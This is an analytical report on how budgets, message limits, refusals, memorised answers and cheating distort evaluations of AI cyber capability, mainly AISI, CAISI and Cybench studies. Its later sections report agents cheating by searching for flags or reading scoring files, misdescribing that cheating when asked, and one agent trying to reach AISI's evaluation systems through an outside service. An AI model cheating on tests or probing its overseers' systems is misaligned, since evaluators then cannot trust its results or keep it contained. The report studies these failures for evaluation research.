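Here *N* is the number of attempts, *s*ᵢ is the final score of attempt *i*, and *κ*ᵢ is the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. The last factor is 1 if *κ*ᵢ is within the budget and 0 otherwise. Suppose an evaluator makes five attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens. Three succeed, after 1, 4 and 30 million tokens, and two fail. The curve rises to 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 4 million and 60% at 30 million.

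A curve built this way never falls, because a correct answer still counts even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one. The method also assumes that an agent would work the same way with a small budget as with a large one, which may not be true if the agent is told its limit.

### The log-linear pattern

On AISI's security tasks, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. On a chart with a logarithmic budget axis, that is a straight line:

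*S*(*b*) = *S*(*b*₀) + *g* · log₂(*b*/*b*₀)

where *b*₀ is a starting budget and *g* is the gain per doubling. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 times the budget, or log₂ 25 = 4.64 doublings, so *g* is 25 / 4.64 = 5.4 points per doubling. The table extends the same line.

| Budget per attempt | Success rate on this line |
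|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% |
| 10 million | 17.5% |
| 50 million | 30% |
| 100 million | 35% |
| 2.4 billion | 60% |

The first 25 points took an extra 48 million tokens per attempt, and the next 30 would take more than 2 billion. The line also cannot rise past a 100% success rate, and real curves often flatten much earlier, so extending one far past the tested budgets is risky.

The pattern probably comes from the mix of tasks. If a suite had one task that took 1 million tokens, one that took 2 million, one that took 4 million and so on, each doubling of the budget would add one solved task. A suite with many tasks that took 20 to 40 million tokens would produce a curve that is steep in that range. The gain per doubling depends on the tasks as well as the model, so it isn't comparable between suites.

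### Larger budgets on AISI's security tasks

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical ones. Each organization tested models released in or before November 2025 on part of its own private set of security tasks. AISI allowed 50 million total tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or something similar to keep long runs going.

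Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. On a suite of about 70 tasks, that would be five or six. These were some of the harder tasks, which matter most to a government trying to find the limit of a model's ability. Older models gained less from the extra tokens. AISI says its samples were large enough to show that success rises with budget, but too small to estimate the success rates precisely. It also says it couldn't fully separate the harness's contribution from the model's.

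The effect is stronger on AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the network with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, with up to 100 million tokens, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With a limit of 10 million, neither would have completed it, and only the number of steps they finished would have distinguished them from much weaker models.

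AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, needs an even larger budget. It simulates a company that does sensitive research, with stronger defenses than The Last Ones and no planted route to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which had one more run cut short by an infrastructure fault.

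GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A limit of 50 million tokens would therefore have stopped at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs before they succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. If cost was proportional to tokens, that run used about 22 million, and a limit of 10 million would have given the model a score of zero, even though it succeeds every time.

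On a single task like this, the success rate stays at zero for tens of millions of tokens and then climbs to 100%, whereas for a suite of tasks it rises gradually.

The conditions favored the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, nobody was monitoring the network or responding to alarms, and a misconfigured router gave the agents more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI still treats the result as a minimum, because a better harness or a larger budget could improve it.

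### Curves on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens outside security. They ran six closed models on five other benchmarks, with five attempts per task both with and without feedback on answers, and added existing AISI data on security tasks. The study covers 12 models and seven benchmarks in all. The table shows the average rise in success across models between the largest budget that other evaluators typically use and the largest in the study. The last column gives this rise in points per tenfold increase in budget, assuming that each tenfold increase adds the same number of points.

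| Benchmark | Typical budget | Tested budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
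| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on the two software benchmarks would improve little beyond typical budgets. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro but less so for Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench's gain looks small mainly because the budget rose by only 37%, from about 7.3 million to 10 million tokens. Per tenfold increase in budget, its gain is close to FrontierMath's. Both of these rates are rough, because the 7.3 million is an estimate converted from a time limit and the FrontierMath set has only 12 tasks. Still, Terminal-Bench is the benchmark closest to security work, and its results give no reason to expect security agents to stop improving at 10 million tokens.

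On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag security tasks, all ten models were also still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had stopped improving, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the oldest of the five) at a low level and Mythos Preview (the newest) at a high one.

Newer models usually gained more from large budgets. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues separated three kinds of improvement. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two attempts, reliability is how often it solves those tasks, and efficiency is how few output tokens it needs. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis and greater reliability on all but HealthBench. They were more efficient on only four, including the capture-the-flag tasks. Despite these average gains, AISI reports that newer models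 did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

If measured success rises faster with the budget for the stronger of two models, testing both on a small budget understates the gap between them. This could affect comparisons between closed and open-weight models, but McFadyen and colleagues tested only models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so their study doesn't show how fast success rises for open-weight models.

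### Task length and time horizons

The number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a task takes a skilled person. AISI plotted the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each task against the human time, for 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit. The points roughly follow a power law:

tokens ∝ (human time)^*α*, with *α* between about 0.7 and 1.0

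A task that takes twice as long needs twice as many tokens if *α* is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if *α* is 0.7. A fixed token limit therefore tends to cut off the longest tasks first.

AISI also estimates that a task needs roughly thousands of tokens if it takes a person a minute, millions if it takes an hour and billions if it takes a week. These estimates are hard to reconcile with the power law. Even with *α* at 1, if a one-hour task took 2 million tokens, a 40-hour task would take only 80 million. Individual tasks also vary a great deal. Mythos Preview solved all six of the AISI tasks estimated to take eight hours or more on every attempt, using no more than 2.5 million tokens each. The power law is useful for choosing a generous token limit but not for predicting how many tokens a particular task will need. The data also leave out tasks that no agent has solved, some of which may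 need far more tokens than the trend suggests.

AISI calculates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that the model would complete with a given probability, usually 80%. It fits a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 80%. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models under the same limit had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

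AISI keeps this low limit so that it can compare new models with old ones. When it removed the limit, the newest models solved so many of the tasks that it couldn't calculate a horizon for them. The limit also hides a lot of ability, as later estimates show:

| Model | Horizon with 2.5 million tokens | Horizon with 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
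| The current best | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

With 20 times the tokens, the horizon grew six- or sevenfold. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because it probably extends the fitted curve beyond any task the models attempted. The longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI described the suite earlier in the year. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and AISI had few human timings for them.

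The budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A horizon that doubled every 4.7 months would double about every 2.9 months if the trend were 60% steeper. Using horizons to estimate how far one model trails another requires the same budget for both, because a difference in budget alone could account for a sixfold gap.

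### The message limit in CTI-REALM

A limit can also make a model look worse than its competitors only because it takes more steps. The clearest evidence comes from Garg and colleagues, who tested 19 open-weight and seven closed models on CTI-REALM's 50 detection-writing tasks. They used the same harness and scoring for every model and compared the benchmark's usual limit of 70 messages with a limit of 300.

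A run scores zero if the model reaches the limit before submitting, so each such run can lower the model's average over 50 runs by as much as 0.02. DeepSeek V4 Flash ran out in 12 of its 50 runs and scored 0.51. In another set of runs with a limit of 250 messages, it submitted in time in every run and scored 0.62.

The 12 tasks left unfinished the first time seem to have been harder than the rest. The 38 runs that finished within 70 messages must have averaged about 0.67 to produce an overall score of 0.51. If the model scored the same on those 38 tasks the second time, it averaged about 0.46 on the other 12. Scoring the unfinished runs as zero understated what the model could do, but excluding them from the average would have overstated it.

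With 70 messages, the open-weight Kimi K3 had the highest score, 0.69. It was 0.010 ahead of the best closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.042 to 0.055, so the results did not show a clear difference between them. The next table gives results for selected models with the limit raised. The score is the benchmark's own. The benchmark never runs the detection query that an agent submits, so Garg and colleagues also ran the queries on 36 tasks and measured how well the returned events matched those from the reference queries.

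| Model | Weights | Score | Match when the query is run | Cost of 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash | open | 0.74 | 0.70 | $2 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 0.72 | 0.70 | $32 |
| Grok-4.6 | closed | 0.71 | 0.78 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 0.69 | 0.71 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 0.68 | 0.74 | at least $9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | open | 0.62 | 0.49 | $1 |

GLM-5.3-flash did about as well as Claude Opus 5 on both measures at roughly a twenty-fifth of the cost. This is strong evidence that a cheap open-weight model can match an expensive closed one on this kind of defensive work. GLM-5.3-flash was also one of the three judges for part of the score, but removing it from the panel left its score unchanged to two decimal places.

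The result doesn't extend to open-weight models in general, whose median on the executed queries was 0.57, compared with 0.71 for closed models. DeepSeek V4 Flash's recovery at the higher limit also looks less impressive by this measure.

Among the ten best models, neither cost nor output length predicted the score well. Costs ranged from $2 to $50, and output length varied about fivefold. Mistral Large 4 produced 1.59 million output tokens and GPT-5.6 Sol produced 313,000, but both scored 0.68.

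### Re-running only the unfinished attempts

For ten models, including GLM-5.3-flash, Claude Opus 5 and Grok-4.6, Garg and colleagues kept the runs that had finished under a lower message limit and repeated only those that had been cut off, with the limit raised to 300 messages. They call this splicing. They reason that a higher limit can't change a run that has already finished.

That is true of each finished run, but the repeated runs are new attempts, not continuations of the old ones. An agent that went off course the first time may finish much sooner the second time. Two GLM-5.3-flash runs reached a limit of 250 messages. When the team repeated them with a limit of 500, they finished in 91 and 60 messages.

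To see how this affects a score, suppose an agent finishes within the lower limit with probability *q*. Its short runs score *r*ₛ on average, and its longer ones would score *r*ₗ if they had room to finish. With the higher limit from the start, its expected score is

*q* *r*ₛ + (1 − *q*) *r*ₗ

With splicing, an agent whose first run is too long gets a second draw. Its chance of ending up with a short run rises from *q* to 1 − (1 − *q*)², so its expected score changes by

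*q*(1 − *q*)(*r*ₛ − *r*ₗ)

If *q* is 0.8 and the average score is 0.75 for short runs and 0.45 for long runs, splicing raises the overall score from 0.69 to about 0.74. Splicing would lower the score if long runs scored higher than short ones, but long runs often come from agents that are stuck.

GLM-5.3-flash's published score of 0.743 combines a run limited to 150 messages with repeats of two of its 50 tasks. A complete run with a limit of 300 scored 0.703, which would put the model third, behind Kimi K3 and Grok-4.6. Chance variation on the other 48 tasks is a more likely explanation for the gap than the repeats. Two tasks can raise the average by at most 0.04, so the repeats could account for the whole gap only if both scored perfectly and both original runs would have scored zero had they continued.

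Measured success also depends on which result is published. The main table uses the higher of GLM-5.3-flash's two results, while Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and Grok-4.6 each had only one run above the usual limit. GLM-5.3-flash's two results average 0.72, about the same as Kimi K3's score. Garg and colleagues disclose the lower result, 0.703, and describe the top places as shared. Even with that result, GLM-5.3-flash is level with Claude Opus 5, so the finding about cost doesn't depend on using the higher one.

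An evaluator can avoid the problem by saving the state of each unfinished run and continuing it with a higher limit. If the harness can't do that, the evaluator should repeat all the tasks, because repeating only the failures gives extra chances to the models that failed most often.

### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with 100 million tokens can spend them on one attempt or divide them among ten. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* succeeds is

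1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Dividing a fixed token budget among more attempts raises the number of attempts, *k*, but lowers each attempt's chance of success, *p*. Suppose the success rate on one task followed AISI's illustration, with 5% at 2 million tokens, 10.4% at 4 million and 15.8% at 8 million. With a budget of 4 million tokens, one long attempt would be slightly better than two short ones (10.4% against 9.8%). With 8 million, two attempts of 4 million would be better than one of 8 million (19.7% against 15.8%). At low success rates, one attempt is better than two of half the length only if doubling the tokens per attempt at least roughly doubles the chance of success.

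The formula can greatly overstate success when an evaluator applies it to a suite's average success rate. On the same line, an attempt with 10 million tokens succeeds 17.5% of the time. If every task had that probability, five such attempts would give a 62% chance of success. But if the model always solved 17.5% of the tasks and never solved the rest, five attempts would still solve only 17.5%. The evaluator has to estimate the probability for each task, apply the formula to each one, and then average the results.

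McFadyen and colleagues used their five benchmarks outside security to compare one attempt at the full budget with ten attempts at a tenth of that budget each. They counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten became better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
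| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Dividing the budget into short attempts helped most on the two benchmarks where the model only had to write an answer. Where it had to work with tools and files, dividing the budget helped only when each attempt had millions of tokens. Newer models also gained less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

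The study didn't make this comparison on security tasks, but the results from The Last Ones suggest that short attempts would fail on them. No model finished that network with less than 30 million tokens, so ten attempts of 10 million each would probably all fail. Repeating attempts helps a great deal once each one is long enough. Three full attempts would raise the chance of at least one success from 60% to about 94% for Mythos Preview, and from 30% to about 66% for GPT-5.5.

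Starting again also becomes more attractive late in a long run. Liu and colleagues rated agents' solutions to open-ended problems by comparing them in pairs, much as chess ratings compare players. They proved that if an agent makes independent attempts and keeps the best, its rating rises in proportion to the logarithm of the tokens spent. After their first few compactions, real agents improved no faster than this, so continuing may by then help no more than starting again. They also found that larger budgets favored more parallel sessions.

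Making several attempts also helps only if someone can tell which one succeeded. An attacker can usually do this more easily than a team choosing between ten detection rules.

### Telling a plateau from a limit in the test

A curve can flatten because the model has reached the limit of its ability, because the harness has stopped the runs, or because the suite has no harder tasks left. These cases need different responses, and they can't be told apart from the curve alone.

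McFadyen and colleagues look for a plateau by measuring the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

*g* = (*S*(*cap*) − *S*(*cap*/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The paper treats a curve as flat if *g* is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in the budget. That threshold is very low for the amount of data. Each model made 355 attempts at the capture-the-flag tasks, five on each of 71 tasks. One success in the last doubling of the budget gives a *g* of 0.94, just under the threshold, and two give 1.87. On FrontierMath, with 60 attempts per model and feedback condition, one such success gives 5.5. The statement that all ten models were still improving on the security tasks therefore means that each had at least two successes in the last doubling, which could still be a small gain. The number of tasks that agents solved only in the last doubling would be more informative.

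Evaluators also need to know why the unsuccessful runs ended. On HealthBench, success barely changed between 16,000 and 10 million tokens, the clearest apparent plateau in the study. But almost none of those runs came close to using 10 million tokens, because the harness ended at least 99.5% of them when the model kept submitting equivalent answers. The models ran out of new answers under those rules, so the flat curve provides little evidence about what they could do with millions of tokens of useful work. Fresh attempts did help, raising success from 50% to 78%.

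On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, 34.5% of runs without feedback used the whole token budget, so more tokens might well have helped. Statisticians call such runs censored observations, because they show only that the agent needed more than the limit, if it could solve the task at all. A run that ended early because the agent gave up is instead evidence about the agent's persistence. Recording both simply as failures hides this difference.

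Raising one limit can also make a model run into another. After Kassianik and colleagues doubled DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending cap, it reached the message limit more often on the Splunk investigation. Testing whether extra budget helps on that task would require raising both limits.

Some plateaus do seem to reflect the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped progressing on The Last Ones well before 100 million tokens, while newer models under nearly the same protocol continued. The two oldest models on FrontierMath also flattened earlier than the rest. AISI says many models before late 2025 gained little from extra budget because they lost track of what they had done, couldn't recover from failures and planned poorly over long runs. A different harness might have reduced some of these problems, so even these plateaus are limits of a model in a particular harness.

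When a suite is too easy for a model, the success rate levels off near its maximum as the budget grows. GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth on every attempt without the limit. Measuring any further gains from larger budgets would require harder tasks.

If the curve is flat, an evaluator should first check how many unsuccessful runs used their full token budget. If most did and the last doubling added nothing, the plateau is probably real for that model and harness. If another limit stopped most of them, the evaluator should relax it on a few of the unsolved tasks and continue the runs. AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget for its own tests, the point at which a model stops solving new tasks. Until an evaluator has found that point, a score is a lower bound, and the report should include the success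 rate at two or three smaller budgets to show how fast it was still rising.

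## Refusals, leaked answers and cheating

If an agent refuses the task in its first reply, a larger token budget can't help, and the model looks less capable than it is. A model can also look more capable than it is if the agent remembers a published solution or finds one during the run, because it can then succeed without the skill being tested. Both problems can distort comparisons between open-weight and closed models, which don't refuse equally often and may not have memorised the same answers.

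### Counting refusals

On Cybench, Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which measures the performance a customer gets. To estimate ability, an evaluator could instead leave refused attempts out of the average. The last column of the table shows this average, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Refused attempts (of 117) | Success rate, refusals as failures | Success rate, refusals left out |
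|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 86.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 76.2% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% | – |

DeepSeek V4 Flash ranks second if refusals count as failures, but fifth of the six models with a score if they are left out. Leaving refusals out gives a fair estimate of ability only if the refused tasks are no harder than the others, and Sol's 100% comes from 11 attempts. Based on these results, Sol's success rate without refusals could be anywhere between 9.4% and 100%.

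A later run narrows that range. After the team's account passed the first tier of OpenAI's Trusted Verification around July 20, 2026, Sol's score rose to 87.2% and Terra's to 85.5%. Both are well below the figures in the last column, so leaving out refusals probably overstated what the models could do, unless refusals also caused most of the remaining failures. Verification can't explain all the changes, though, because Luna's score fell to 72.6% and Sol's score on the Splunk investigation fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. The team warns that OpenAI may have changed the service between the two runs.

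The count also depends on how the evaluator identifies refusals. Kassianik and colleagues' harness checked for a filter notice from the provider, or for a reply that made no tool call and contained a typical phrase of apology, inability or policy. It stopped the attempt as soon as it found either. An agent that got stuck and wrote that it was unable to continue could therefore be counted as refusing. This may be why all seven of GPT-5.5's failures appear as refusals, which a person could check by reading the transcripts.

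### Testing with safeguards switched off

Developers of closed models train them to decline some requests (a model-level safeguard) and run separate filters that block requests or replies (a system-level safeguard). *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of 107 biology tasks, counts the two separately. For most combinations of model and harness, the provider's filter blocked more requests than the model declined. If the same is true in security, many refusals are better evidence about the service than about the model. An open-weight model run privately has no such filter unless the operator adds one.

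CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of closed models, but every model, including GLM-5.2, kept its model-level safeguards, so refusals could still have lowered the capability scores. In a separate safeguards test, CAISI used the public versions and counted how many messages each model completed on ten ExploitBench tasks before refusing or being blocked. GLM-5.2 never refused in that test, but it refused most of 30 single requests that stated a malicious purpose. A test made up of openly malicious requests would therefore have been a poor guide to how GLM-5.2 behaves as an agent.

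AISI met few refusals from open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally declined a task, usually in reverse engineering, and AISI ran those tasks again.

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive security tasks that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave it, while the closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete CyberGym. Independent researchers will continue to have this problem because developers usually give versions without filters only to governments and selected partners. Outsiders can therefore measure an open-weight model's capabilities more fully than those of some closed models, which they can test only as far as the service permits.

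### Answers the model already knows

Many security benchmarks use old competition puzzles whose solutions are on the web. A model may have read those solutions during training, a problem known as contamination. Kassianik and colleagues checked for contamination on the Splunk investigation by giving six models the questions but no access to the logs or any tools.

| Model | With logs and tools | Question only |
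|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 54.9% |

GPT-5.5 earned more than half the points without seeing any evidence. When the team also supplied the answers to earlier questions, as it did in the full test, Sol's score without tools rose to 77.2%.

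The first column minus the second shows how much of a score depends on the logs, which is 74 points for Fable and 26 for GPT-5.5. Fable's result is therefore much better evidence of skill at investigation, even though Opus 4.8 and Sol scored higher. The difference isn't a corrected score, because a model that remembers an answer might also have been able to find it, and some answers may be easy to guess.

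All six models are closed. Without the same check on DeepSeek V4 Flash, it is unclear how much of Claude Opus 4.8's 21-point lead over it on this test comes from memory. The check takes little compute because it needs no tools and only one short answer per question. Kassianik and colleagues also suggest changing details in the questions, using recent incidents, and keeping some questions private.

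### Private tests

A private test is much harder to memorise. CAISI used one, PortBench, to check Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability lies between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. PortBench tests how well models translate programs from one language to another, and GLM-5.2 scored well below even the older Opus 4.6.

That contradicts the claim but doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 had memorised public tests. Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.2 by 12 points on the public SWE-bench Verified (87.1% to 75.3%) and by 19 on PortBench (60.7% to 41.7%). But gaps in percentage points shrink as scores approach 100%, and Opus 4.8's odds of success (successes divided by failures) were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. GPT-5.5's lead in odds, by contrast, grew from a factor of 1.4 on the public test to 5 on the private one. The two tests measure different skills, so contamination is only one possible explanation.

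PortBench is a software test. CAISI's two main security benchmarks for GLM-5.2, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, are public, and so are the two older ones used in its combined estimate.

AISI and Irregular keep their security tasks private, which makes their results hard for others to check. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the model did best on a suite of narrow tasks and solved nothing in two suites of longer ones. It describes three of the narrow tasks that the model solved, but doesn't give the number of tasks or the size of the budgets. A reader can't tell whether the model failed because it lacked skill, its budget was too small or the tasks were faulty.

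Researchers disagree about how to weigh these problems. Kassianik and colleagues still find the public Splunk data useful because others can repeat their tests and check their costs. The paper *CTFusion*, however, argues that only live, unreleased challenges offer a lasting solution for hacking puzzles. Private tests can also leak, because running one on a closed model usually means sending the tasks to the developer's servers. An evaluator can run an open-weight model without showing the tasks to anyone.

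Another way to avoid contamination is to test models on real software with unknown flaws, since no model can have memorised a bug that nobody has found. In Irregular's FrontierCyber suite, agents do open-ended research on real targets. However, nobody knows how many flaws a target has, so a run that finds nothing is hard to interpret. ExploitBench uses flaws in V8 from after 2023, but the fixes are public and newer models may have been trained on them.

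GLM-5.2 performs close to Claude Opus 4.6 on both CAISI's public security benchmarks and AISI's private narrow tasks, and Irregular puts it in a similar range. This agreement is reassuring because memorised answers to the public puzzles wouldn't have helped on the private ones. Evaluators could make private results easier to trust by publishing the number of tasks, the limits and a few retired examples.

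### Cheating during the run

An agent that doesn't remember a solution may look for one. Developers often reward models in training for passing automatic checks, and a model can learn to pass a check without doing the task. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, warns that evaluators therefore have to look for loopholes in their own tests.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat on some of its security tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. AISI treats these rates as minimums because it used another model to detect the attempts, and that model can miss some.

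In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible. The agent tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is an unreliable check. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either, and AISI couldn't see the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. An evaluator who runs an open-weight model can at least read everything it writes. For its published capability results, AISI has people review the transcripts.

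### How much cheating changes scores

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. The team, from the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models from seven providers. Each model attempted every task once under each of three prompts, with at most 30 minutes or 1,000 steps per attempt. The agents had a shell, Python and web search.

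The paper counts it as cheating to search the web for the flag or a published solution, or to look for the answer in the agent's own test environment, for example in the evaluator's files. Looking up a general technique is allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every transcript but missed some suspicious commands, mostly in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so a program searched for these as well. Sonnet then reconsidered the cases where it and the program disagreed, and a person settled any that were still unresolved.

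The baseline prompt didn't mention cheating. A standard instruction told the agent to solve the task legitimately and not to search for the answer. A severe one listed the forbidden actions and warned that taking any of them would mean automatic failure. With the baseline prompt, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once, and 78 of 210 successes (37%) involved cheating.

The next table groups the results by type of model. A clean success is one without cheating.

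| Prompt | Models | All successes | Clean successes | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | open-weight | 32.4% | 21.7% | 27.1% |
| Baseline | closed | 47.8% | 29.1% | 37.1% |
| Standard | open-weight | 34.8% | 30.0% | 14.5% |
| Standard | closed | 47.8% | 40.6% | 21.7% |
| Severe | open-weight | 29.5% | 27.5% | 6.8% |
| Severe | closed | 41.5% | 39.1% | 9.7% |

The open-weight group contains the nine models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The paper labels models as open-weight by provider, so the group may include some that were available only through an interface. The standard results for closed models leave out Grok 4.20, which ended most of its attempts almost immediately.

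Closed models probably lead by about 12 points on these tasks. That was the gap under the severe prompt, where cheating was rare, whether every success counted or only clean ones. At baseline, the lead is 15 points if every success counts and 7 if only clean ones do. The higher figure includes looked-up answers, and the lower one is right only if models couldn't have solved any task on which they cheated. That assumption fails badly for Claude Opus 4.8, which had 19 successes at baseline, only 8 of them clean, but 20 with the standard instruction, all clean. Its raw baseline score was therefore inflated much less than the paper's factor of 2.4 suggests.

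Whether the baseline behavior was cheating is also debatable. The harness gave agents a search tool and did not forbid using it to find solutions, so a model could reasonably have treated this as allowed. The label matters more for judging a model's honesty than for measuring its skill, because downloading a flag is no evidence that a model can solve the puzzle.

Cheating fell from 33.0% of attempts at baseline to 18.6% with the standard instruction and 8.5% with the severe one. Across all models, clean successes rose from 26.1% to 36.0% and 34.4% respectively. But the severe instruction may have hurt some models. Opus 4.8 fell from 20 successes to 14, a drop of six tasks, which exceeds the paper's estimate that two runs differ by four tasks by chance.

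Instructions didn't stop all cheating. Eight models still had successes that involved cheating under the severe prompt. The number of attempts that involved searching the web for solutions fell from 161 to 25, but the number that involved looking for answers in the test environment rose from 15 to 20. Kouremetis and colleagues conclude that evaluators also need to cut off internet access, isolate the agent from the scoring files and use unreleased tasks.

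Earlier audits of Cybench found much less cheating than the 37% that Kouremetis and colleagues reported. CAISI reported cheating in about 0.3% of its logs, and a study called Meerkat found it in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%). Kouremetis and colleagues used a broader definition, included failed attempts, and supplied a search tool without forbidding its misuse. Their figure therefore shows the risk of a permissive setup, but it shouldn't be used to correct other Cybench scores.

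### Do open-weight models cheat more?

Open-weight models cheated less in that study, but other tests suggest the opposite. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports December 2026 results from the security company Gray Swan, which ran models through 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, the lowest rate, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Models from Z.ai and Moonshot AI, which publish their weights, cheated in at least 10% of cases, but so did the closed models Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

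The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench gives much higher figures. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* lists cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 75% for DeepSeek and for Gemini, and 78% for Grok. Anthropic and DeepSeek rank the other way round in *Every Model Cheats*, where DeepSeek's models cheated in 17% of baseline attempts and Anthropic's in 44%.

The tests use different model versions, and neither Gray Swan's nor CheatBench's is limited to security. Still, the results differ so much that an evaluator can't assume a rate from another benchmark or from whether a model's weights are public, and has to check the transcripts of the evaluation itself.

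### Fine-tuning before the test

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on examples of a particular kind of task. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) lists it among the things users can do with a downloaded model but not with Claude or ChatGPT. Some developers do sell limited fine-tuning of closed models, but control what customers may train. For most closed models, an outside evaluator can improve only the prompt and the harness.

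An attacker could therefore have a more capable version of an open-weight model than the one evaluators test. AISI did no special tuning and says its results probably underestimate open-weight models slightly. Tests of closed models without safeguards overestimate what attackers can get from them, because the public can't use those versions. Both errors make the gap between what attackers can get from closed and open-weight models look larger than it is.

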